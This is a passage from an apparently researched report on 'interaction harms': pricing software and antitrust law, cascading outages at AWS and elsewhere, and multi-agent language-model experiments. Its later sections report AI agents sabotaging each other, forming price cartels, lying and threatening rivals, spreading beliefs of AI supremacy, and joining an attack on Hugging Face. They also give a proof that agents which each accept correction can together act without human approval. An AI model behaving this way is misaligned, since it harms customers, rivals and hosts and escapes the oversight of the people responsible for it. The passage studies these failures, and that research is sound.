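The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began using pricing software widely in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied them in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Where only two stations competed, profit margins did not change when one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose (by 28% in the 2020 version of the study). The increase appeared about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

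This is close to a natural experiment on interaction harm, because the software had no measurable effect on margins until it was competing with other software. But the researchers had to use sudden changes in how stations set prices to infer which ones had adopted it. They could not inspect the programs, so they could not show that the software punished price cuts. They also could not rule out that some neighbouring stations bought the same product from the same supplier.

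Pricing algorithms may not need to learn in order to raise prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites Brown and MacKay's finding that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, prices rise for all sellers. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a fast rival will match the cut within the hour. The same review cites Musolff's work on Amazon, which found repricing patterns consistent with collusion without an agreement. For US rental housing, Calder-Wang and Kim found that pricing software made landlords respond faster to demand, lowering rents in downturns and raising them in booms, but they also found signs of coordination between users. The faster response to demand complicates any claim for damages, because a court would have to separate the overcharge from the effect of better forecasting.

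### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree on prices, courts treat the agreement as illegal without asking whether prices rose. Rivals do not violate the law if each independently watches the others and charges a high price, even if all of them know what is happening. EU law also covers looser coordination, known as a *concerted practice*, but still requires some contact between the firms.

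The law prohibits firms from agreeing on prices but allows them to react to their rivals' prices. A ban on reacting would be impractical, because firms have to take account of what their rivals charge, and a judge could hardly order a shop to ignore a price displayed across the street. But the distinction between agreeing and reacting is hard to apply to programs that can reach the same prices as a cartel without any communication.

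People who agree to fix prices are still at fault when software carries out their plan. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to conspiring with rivals to fix prices using algorithms. Cases are harder when the sellers made no such plan. These cases differ in whether the sellers share a pricing tool and whether that tool uses their private data.

| Arrangement | Position under US federal law |
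|---|---|
| Rivals agree to follow one program's prices | Illegal price-fixing |
| Rivals separately use one program that draws on their private data | Disputed; the Justice Department has sued and reached settlements |
| Rivals separately use one program that keeps their private data apart | Not enough for a claim in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers |
| Rivals use separate programs that react to public prices | Lawful without an agreement |

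### Las Vegas hotels: Gibson v Cendyn

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a shared pricing tool in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Hotel guests complained that competing hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had all licensed GuestRev, a program that recommends room prices. According to its marketing materials, hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations, and an "autopilot" setting could upload prices automatically. But the guests did not allege that the program used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the hotels had adopted it at different times over about a decade.

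On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the program, and argued instead that the separate licences had together raised prices. Judge Carlos Bea, writing for the court, rejected this argument. A business may hire the same adviser as its competitors, and these licences left each hotel free to set its own prices and did not weaken its reasons to compete.

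The court also refused to judge the licences "in the aggregate", because none of them had a separate effect on competition. This reasoning is a serious obstacle to claims about interaction harms, because a court that requires each agreement to have its own harmful effect will find nothing unlawful when the harm comes only from the combination.

The decision has limits. Bea noted that the analysis might change if the software shared hotels' confidential information, and left open whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to someone else. That question will matter more if companies let AI agents set prices without human approval. The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the Justice Department takes a stricter view and that other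 appeals courts could disagree with the Ninth Circuit.

### RealPage and private data

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used competing landlords' private data and helped align their rents. In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement. REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* reports that RealPage would stop using rivals' nonpublic data to set rents, and that any nonpublic data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. The models could not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.

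RealPage would pay no financial penalty under its settlement with the Department of Justice, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). Fortune (2025) quotes RealPage's lawyer as saying that the company's past use of nonpublic data had lowered rents, because the rents people pay are usually lower than advertised ones. By then, more than two dozen property managers had settled claims over their use of the software.

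A later settlement between the Justice Department and Willow Bridge, a property manager, sets more exact limits. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) allows pricing software to use advertised rents and other information the public can readily find. It bars the company's own software from using other firms' nonpublic data or pooling such data from properties with different owners. Outside software must not reward Willow Bridge for accepting the software's recommendations. The company admits no wrongdoing.

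These terms target the shared tool and would do little about separate programs that react to each other, because those programs need only advertised prices. The programs in Frick's simulations had data only on market prices and their own profits.

Some claims against RealPage continue. A federal judge in Tennessee ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and court orders against the company and landlords, but could not pursue claims on behalf of residents already covered by private settlements, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge in the District of Columbia cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date.

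### New statutes in California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates *common pricing algorithms* in every industry. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke explains that the term covers any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. The data need not be private. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting its recommendations.

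The first of these prohibitions still requires a conspiracy, so lawyers from Sheppard Mullin think the law may largely repeat existing rules, according to PYMNTS. The change in procedure could matter more. The California Legislature's analysis says a complaint need only make a conspiracy plausible, without including facts that tend to rule out independent action. More claimants could then get far enough to demand internal documents and program records. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether federal courts will apply the easier standard.

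New York went further, but only for housing. Its law, the first statewide ban of its kind, took effect on 15 December 2025 and restricts software that recommends rents, renewal terms or occupancy levels. The law treats landlords as having agreed not to compete if they knowingly or recklessly follow recommendations from software that combines several landlords' data, so a claimant would not have to prove an actual agreement, which is usually the hardest part.

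RealPage sued over New York's rent software law, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech. A federal judge in Manhattan granted a preliminary injunction after finding the company "marginally" likely to win on its speech claim, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The order blocks part of the law, as PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reported in November. New York has asked the court to reconsider. If other courts follow this provisional ruling, states may find it harder to ban pricing advice than to ban the sharing of private data.

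Neither statute clearly covers two companies that each write their own program and let it react to public prices. One proposal is to regulate how such programs learn. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes an approach by Hartline and colleagues based on *regret*, the extra profit a seller could have earned by pricing differently against the prices its rivals charged. Under the simplest definition, a program has no regret if, in the long run, it earns at least as much as it would have with the best single fixed price. Some families of these algorithms provably reach competitive prices when all sellers use them, and a regulator could check for regret without proving that the sellers had an agreement.

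The condition that all sellers use them matters. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* cites a 2025 result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which one seller uses an algorithm that meets the simple no-regret standard, and a second chooses the most profitable way to price against it. Prices still rise above the competitive level.

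## Cascading failures among connected online services

Online services react to each other's delays and errors much as pricing programs react to each other's prices. When someone pays in an online shop, the shop's website may call a payment service, which calls a fraud checker, which calls a database. Engineers write rules for what each program should do if the next one is slow or doesn't respond. Each rule usually makes sense for the program that follows it, but together the rules can cause programs to send more work to a failing service just when it can handle less.

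### How sensible reactions overload a neighbour

A program that calls another service normally sets a *timeout*, the longest it will wait for an answer. Without one, a single unresponsive service could hold up its callers forever. But the service may keep working on a request after the caller has given up. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of a handbook for engineers, gives the example of a caller that waits ten seconds for a server so busy that requests spend eleven seconds in its queue. If the server then processes the request, the work is wasted because the caller has already stopped waiting.

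Long timeouts can also turn a small failure into a large one. Google describes a website that can handle 1,000 requests at once. It receives 1,000 requests a second and finishes each in a tenth of a second, so it normally handles only 100 at a time. Then part of a database disappears, and 5% of requests hang until they time out after 100 seconds. These requests arrive at 50 a second, so 5,000 of them would be open at once, which is more than the website can handle. About 80% of all requests then fail, although only 5% needed the missing data.

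After a timeout, the caller usually retries. Retries work well against brief, random failures. If a call succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, one retry raises the success rate to 99.99%, as IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* calculates. But if calls fail because the service is overloaded, each retry adds to the overload. Suppose a service can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and callers retry those a second later, on top of 10,100 new requests. The service now rejects 200, then 300 the next second, and so on.

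Retries multiply when several layers make them. In another of Google's examples, a click on a web page passes through the page's own code, a website server and a backend service before it reaches a database. Each of the three layers tries up to four times, and each try by the page or the server starts a new round of tries in the next layer. If the database is failing, one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on it. An AI agent that clicked four times before giving up would bring the total to 256.

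No layer makes more than four attempts at a request, so a test of one layer would show nothing alarming. Google advises engineers to retry at only one layer, limit the total number of retries, and wait longer after each failure, with some random variation so that callers don't all retry at once. Retrying at only one layer requires knowing what the other layers do, which is difficult if other companies run them.

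*Failover*, which moves traffic from broken machines to working ones, can spread an overload from one group of servers to another. If a group is handling 1,000 requests a second and a neighbouring group's failure raises that to 1,200, its servers may start to crash and handle far fewer than 1,000. Failover then sends their traffic to the next group. *Caches*, which store recent answers to reduce the load on slower systems, can also lead to overloads. If a cache answers 90% of requests, the database handles only the other 10%. When a restart empties the cache, the database suddenly receives ten times its usual load.

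### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Overloads that continue after their trigger is gone are called *metastable failures*. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) proposed a common framework for them, based on years of experience running large systems.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a simple case in which a server can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. The server catches up after a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the backlog keeps growing even though clients have gone back to making 30 new requests per step.

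The tipping point is a queue of about 140 messages, which takes the server four steps to work through, so clients resend every new request that joins the back of it. The server then receives at least 60 messages per step, 30 new and 30 repeated, but can process only 35. As the queue grows, clients resend each request more times. If clients never resent anything, the server would clear the same queue in 28 steps. A tester who tried only small surges would conclude that the system was safe.

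Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace such failures to cycles in which each component destabilises another by trying to stabilise itself. These failures closely resemble interaction harms. In their example, the clients could have prevented the failure by waiting longer after each failed attempt, or the server could have prevented it by processing original requests before repeated ones. If different companies ran the clients and the server, each could reasonably blame the other.

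Ending a metastable failure often takes drastic action. Google gives the example of a service that crashes at 11,000 requests a second and does not recover when demand falls to 9,000, because most of its servers are still down. If only a tenth of them are working, the operator must turn away most customers, cutting demand to about 1,000 requests a second, before the rest can restart.

These failures occur at more than one company. Bronson and colleagues drew their examples from Facebook, and Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, then looked for more in public incident reports from many organisations. Brooker (2021), an engineer, welcomed the original paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because the problem was already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research. The better known the pattern is, the harder it becomes for a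 company to argue that nobody could have foreseen it, though predicting a particular failure is still harder than recognising the pattern. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, combine mathematical models, simulators and emulated services to find the conditions in which a service becomes vulnerable, but an engineer using this approach would also need realistic figures for the neighbouring services.

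### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia region disrupted customers for about fourteen and a half hours. AWS published a detailed account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which gives all times in US Pacific time.

The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses, called a plan. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so that the others can carry on if one breaks. Shortly before midnight on 19 October, two Enactors collided:

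1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address record.
3. The second Enactor then began a routine clean-up of old plans. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It relied on its earlier check, which was now out of date.
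4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and so emptied the record.

From 11:48 p.m., programs that looked up DynamoDB's main address found nothing. The deletion also stopped every Enactor from applying new plans, so the spare copies could not repair the record. Staff repaired it by hand, and customers could connect again by 2:40 a.m.

Most of the outage was still to come. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, uses a manager program that holds a temporary lease on each physical server and renews it through regular checks. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases expired while it was unreachable. Once DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the description of a metastable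 failure because it continued after its trigger was gone.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the manager's machines, which cleared the queues. The manager renewed all the leases by 5:28, but the delay had created a backlog of network settings, so new virtual computers started without working connections.

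That backlog affected the load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. Their health-check system began using new virtual computers before those computers had received their network settings, and some checks failed on machines that were working. Results alternated between "failed" and "healthy", which added to the system's load and slowed the checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which took working capacity out of service. Engineers restored that capacity at 9:36 by switching off the failover.

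### One firm's defect, or an interaction harm?

AWS attributes the outage to a "latent defect" in its address system. But technically, the initial failure arose from an interaction, because each Enactor followed its rules and one running alone would not have emptied the record. The failure would not have happened if the first Enactor had finished as quickly as its designers expected.

"Defect" is still a fair description. Programmers have long known about *race conditions*, errors that depend on the order in which programs act, and AWS could have looked for this one by running several Enactors together with artificial delays. AWS wrote and ran all the programs involved, so a customer can treat them as a single system that failed, without working out which Enactor was to blame.

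EC2's failure to recover is a better example of an interaction harm, because the manager's rule had apparently worked until a long database outage made thousands of leases expire together. AWS promised to fix the race condition, test how the manager recovers, and limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once. If separate companies had run the address system, the database, the virtual computers and the load balancers, each could have blamed another's program, and none could have made all of those changes.

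An outage at Facebook on 4 October 2021 put pressure on other companies' systems. According to Facebook, a maintenance command disconnected its data centres from one another. Its DNS servers followed a rule to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, since that normally meant a local connection problem. This time they all lost contact and withdrew, so nobody could reach Facebook's services for about six hours. Apps and people kept trying to connect, and Cloudflare, which runs a public address-lookup service, reported 30 times its usual number of queries. Its service kept working, though a small share of users got slower answers. If it had failed, a mistake at Facebook and retry rules written by many other companies would together have stopped people from reaching unrelated websites.

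### CrowdStrike, a fault that needed no interaction

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike caused a much wider failure on 19 July 2024, when it released a faulty update to its security software. The update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The harm could spread without the computers interacting because so many organisations had installed the same software. Delta Air Lines alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on one computer.

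Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reported that Delta put its losses at $500 million in revenue and extra costs. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October. In May 2025, Judge Ellerbe let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, along with a narrowed claim that CrowdStrike had fraudulently promised not to create an "unauthorized back door". She dismissed other claims, including product liability, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The ruling decided only which claims could go ahead. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike reported to investors on the quarter that ended in April 2026.

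Although the defect was obvious, Delta and CrowdStrike disagree about why the loss was so large. According to ASIS International, a security industry association, CrowdStrike argues in its own federal lawsuit that other major airlines were operating almost normally by the next day, while Delta struggled for days. If Delta's systems did slow its recovery, the update that stopped the flights does not by itself explain why the disruption lasted so long.

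### How contracts settle who pays

A contract often limits what a customer can recover before anyone examines fault. Many online providers promise a level of availability and offer *service credits*, which are discounts on a later bill, if they miss it. Suppose a provider promises 99.99% availability each month and gives a 10% credit for anything between 99% and 99.99%. A 172-minute outage, as long as DynamoDB's, would reduce availability in a 31-day month to about 99.6%. A shop that paid $1,000 a month would get $100, even if it had lost $50,000 in sales. Credits are quick and require no proof of carelessness, but they are based on the price of the service rather than the customer's loss, and some contracts make them the only remedy for downtime.

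Contracts also cap damages and exclude *consequential* losses, the indirect results of a failure, such as lost business. Delta's contract with CrowdStrike contains both kinds of limit, and CrowdStrike has asked a federal court to enforce them. CrowdStrike's lawyer has put its liability to Delta at less than $10 million, under 2% of the loss Delta claims. By comparison, CrowdStrike recorded about $18 million in net expenses from the incident and related matters in the three months to April 2026 alone. The gross negligence claim matters because courts are often less willing to enforce such limits when a company has been extremely careless. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Georgia law to keep any damages in the single-digit millions anyway.

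Other customers have settled with less publicity. CrowdStrike told investors that its settlement offers to certain customers were too small to matter to its accounts and that insurance would cover them entirely.

People further down the chain usually have no contract with the company that failed. Its liability caps therefore don't bind them, but they have to sue in tort, where courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. Airline passengers who sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance lost for a different reason. According to CrowdStrike (2025), a federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons. The passengers then asked the full court to rehear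 the case (Chiem, 2026). They say that being stranded caused stress and physical injuries, so their claims are not purely financial. The ground for dismissal is specific to air travel and would not protect a software company whose update shut down a hospital or a bank.

Passengers do have a contract with their airline, and *Class action filed against Delta Air Lines for CrowdStrike outage* (Croft, 2025) reports that some have sued Delta. If they win, Delta would have to pay for a failure that CrowdStrike started, and might be unable to recover the money because of the limits in its contract with CrowdStrike.

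Insurance can fill some of these gaps, though insurers may dispute claims. United Airlines' cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owes nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

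## Language-model agents that are safe alone and harmful together

Researchers who study language-model agents can give the same job to one agent and to a group of agents built on the same model, then compare the results. A similar test is impossible for the flash crash, because nobody can rerun it with one trading firm removed. In several experiments from 2026, the groups of agents did worse than single agents, but not every bad result was an interaction harm.

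### Teams that drop the ethical question

The most thorough comparison is by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They wrote twelve tasks in which the profitable answer conflicts with the ethical one. In ten of them, a client asks a consultancy for a business plan, and each request resembles a real case in which a US agency accused a company of breaking the law. For example, one client is a regional bank that wants higher profits, which the lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a software team builds a program. One program recommends news, and false stories attract more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

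Either one agent did the whole job, or a team divided it into roles such as research director and cost specialist. The agents on the consultancy team worked together by email. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told the lone consultant to imagine a discussion among the same roles. An AI grader then scored each plan for business value and for compliance with the principles Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow.

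With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' business plans were better than the lone agents' but less ethical, scoring 2.92 points lower on a 1-to-7 ethics scale. Lone agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Crowdworkers who rated 74 of the plans also judged the lone agents' plans more ethical, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings reflect ordinary moral judgment rather than expert opinion.

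The agents' messages suggest an explanation. An agent that only had to search the web or forecast revenue seldom considered who might get hurt, whereas an agent working alone could see the whole plan. Some team members objected by email, but their colleagues ignored the objections and then stopped writing to them. On the news task, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to review it. The reviewer approved the strategy, although it had written a more balanced program of its own.

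These results fit the definition of an interaction harm fairly well, because a revenue forecast is harmless by itself. But the lone agents were not always safe. On a task about selling painkillers, they scored 5.16 out of 7, compared with 3.42 for the teams. One party also ran every agent, so an injured person could treat the team as a single faulty product, as in the Amazon Web Services outage.

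The effect also depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 on the news task, although lone agents and teams both behaved better than before. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, one of which, GPT-4.1, scored poorly both alone and in a team. Better training of the single model can therefore fix the team's behavior, but a developer has to test the team to know whether it has.

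### Sabotage and overcrowding

The members of those teams shared a goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment on agents with conflicting goals. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours per run.

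Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent locked the others out and then relented. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

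A lone agent has no score here because it would have had nobody to sabotage. Each instruction was reasonable and the trouble came from combining them, as in an interaction harm. But a careful engineer whose work kept being undone would ask a colleague about it before disabling accounts. A tester could check a single agent for the tendency to sabotage by running a simple script that keeps reversing the agent's changes. If the agent attacked the script, it would have an ordinary hidden defect.

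In a clearer example from another Anthropic experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A single agent with such a program might cause no trouble, but many agents had the same idea at once, as copies of one model often do, and together they overloaded the system. In a separate experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their version of a project the same name.

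Groups can also decide badly without any conflict. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts only one agent knew pointed to the right one. A lone agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups chose correctly in about 85% of runs with Mythos 5 and in 17–36% with the other models, over 400 runs per model. This is a failure to pool information rather than misconduct, but it could lead a company that divided a decision among agents to lose money or turn away the right applicant.

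### Cartels, and a cause in training

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. If people did the same, the agreement would be illegal price-fixing under US law, but matching prices from a public list would probably be lawful.

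Similar conduct appeared in Vending-Bench Arena, a benchmark in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson reports that Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson does not give rates for this behavior or compare it with that of an agent operating alone.

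Anthropic blamed two parts of the model's training, one on business tasks and one meant to stop other agents from exploiting it. When Anthropic left both out of the training of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anthropic had in effect run a but-for test on its own decisions, which a claimant could hardly do from outside. The result also makes this a weak example of an interaction harm, because the cause lay in how one company had trained one model. And although a cartel needs at least two members, an agent can cheat a customer by itself.

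### Bad behaviour that spreads

One corrupted agent might also persuade the rest of a group. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and instructed one of them, which could only send messages, to hold a belief and spread it. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the view that AI systems should dominate people. The researchers counted any other agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

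Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones. The belief in AI supremacy took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or either of two Claude models. Fewer agents adopted a belief when the first agent could reach only one of the others. Gemini agents that adopted a harmful belief often stopped their assigned work, but agents in just one of twenty trials sent commands to the cloud service that hosted them.

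In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that if an infected agent converts a proportion *p* of the agents it meets, the belief spreads exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/*p* others. With *p* at 0.2, an infected agent converts an average of 1.2 others in six meetings, so the belief spreads. With four meetings, the average is 0.8 and the belief dies out. This average works like a loop gain, with growth above 1 and decay below it. But the message often changed as it spread, and some harmful beliefs became harmless ones that agents still passed on.

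A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune, though a warning protects only the agents whose operators add it. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Anderson agrees that the spread is easy to prevent at present, but suspects that the experiments did not reproduce the ideas most likely to spread in real groups. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a later paper, argues that inspecting or disabling agents' memories is not enough to stop self-spreading misbehaviour.

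The researchers deliberately corrupted the first agent, so the experiment shows a cascade that starts from a faulty component. The other five agents were separately safe only if the agents they worked with were honest.

The same thing seemed to happen on a far larger scale outside these experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working separately on a difficult cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). In their written reasoning, some agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue.

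This is weak evidence that the group made its members misbehave. Anderson points out that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company traced the behaviour back to more than two months before the attack.

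Working as a group may still have made the agents more capable. An outside investigation, summarised in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that they worked together for days on getting their cheating accepted. But OpenAI ran all of them, so Hugging Face would know whom to sue.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

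The closest match to the definition of an interaction harm is a theoretical result. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that two agents can each be corrigible while the pair is not.

In their model, an agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It is corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as either alternative. Waiting has a benefit, because the person knows whether the action is good and can block a bad one. It also has a cost, because the person sometimes makes mistakes. An agent therefore waits when it is unsure enough. If its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is, the agent waits when

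|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, and σ and β are both 1. The limit is then 0.5, so either agent would ask the manager if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. The first agent expects these results:

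| First agent's choice | Second agent scraps its campaign | Second agent asks | Second agent launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Ask the manager | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Scrap | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

When the first agent acts alone, its best choice is to ask the manager before launching its campaign. But if the second agent launches, asking becomes worse for the first agent than launching, because the manager might decide to run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent faces the same problem with the roles reversed. The only stable outcome is that both launch without asking, even though each would expect a better result if both asked.

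The result holds for a range of expected profits, so it does not depend on the small difference between 0.49 and 0.48. Suppose each agent expects its own campaign to earn *m* and the other to lose *m*. If the second campaign is already running, adding the first changes the profit by an amount with mean 0.8*m* and variance 0.32. By the rule above, the first agent launches if 0.8*m* is more than 0.16, that is, if *m* is above 0.2. The second agent's threshold is 0.3. So for any *m* between 0.3 and 0.5, each agent would ask before launching if it were alone, but launching without asking is a stable outcome for the pair.

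Corrigibility carries over to groups of any size if the campaigns' profits simply add together, because the other agents' campaigns then add the same amount to each of an agent's options. Small departures from additive profits can make corrigibility fail. If running both campaigns earned an extra 0.15, an agent that expected 0.40 from its own would act as though it expected 0.55, which is over the limit.

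The proof makes strong assumptions. The agents choose at the same moment, cannot talk, know each other's beliefs and can override the off switch. Agents that could talk might agree to wait. The manager must also be fallible, since waiting for someone who never made mistakes would never be worse than acting. The proof shows that testing each agent alone can miss the problem, but it does not show that deployed agents have the problem, because language-model agents may not weigh expected payoffs this way.

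In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues described two nations whose cyber-defence systems each fear the other will act first. Each side gets a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, but either outcome is stable once both sides expect it. Companies whose agents compete could face the same problem, with no shared manager to tell both agents to wait.

### When the agents belong to different companies

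Nearly all the experiments above come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and the groups mostly consisted of copies of one model. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, partly because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. Variety should reduce the crowding that occurs when every agent has the same idea. It could also make truces harder to reach, just as the pricing programs in an earlier experiment stopped cooperating when they met rivals they had not trained with. The laboratory results could therefore overstate some dangers of open networks and understate others.

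Researchers at Google DeepMind expect agents to trade with one another in large markets. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in a position paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, that accountability is hard to trace when many agents contribute to a harm. Large networks of agents already exist. *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. The paper adds that little is known about which failures occur when agents run continuously among real people and other agents.

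Researchers can show in a laboratory that a kind of harm is possible and what causes it, because they can change one thing and run the same group of agents again. They cannot measure there how often the harm happens elsewhere, since that depends on whose agents meet and what their owners have told them to do. Once an experiment has shown that one agent may lock another out of a shared system, a company whose agent does this to another company's agent can no longer say that nobody had thought of the possibility. The other company would still have to prove which agent started the conflict, probably with records that the two companies keep separately.

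## Can tests of the parts certify the whole?

Agents that behave well alone can behave badly in a group, and testing each agent more strictly does not in general rule this out, as a very small example proves. But evidence about components can certify a whole system under certain conditions, which two results from engineering identify. Groups of AI agents with different owners seldom meet those conditions.

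### The smallest counterexample

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes an AI agent by its *capabilities*, meaning what it can do, and by rules for how some capabilities make others possible. A rule may require several capabilities at once. In Spera's travel-booking example, the system can book a flight only after it has both found the best price and checked the visa requirements. To judge an agent, a tester starts with its capabilities and applies the rules until they add no new capabilities. The agent is safe if it never reaches a forbidden capability.

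Suppose there are three capabilities and one rule:

- A is reading a company's private files;
- B is sending data over the internet;
- C is leaking the private files, which is forbidden;
- the rule is that A and B together make C possible.

An agent with only A passes because the rule also requires B to reach C. An agent with only B passes for the same reason. If the two work together, they have both A and B, so the rule applies and they can leak the files. This example is the whole proof of Spera's theorem that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one.

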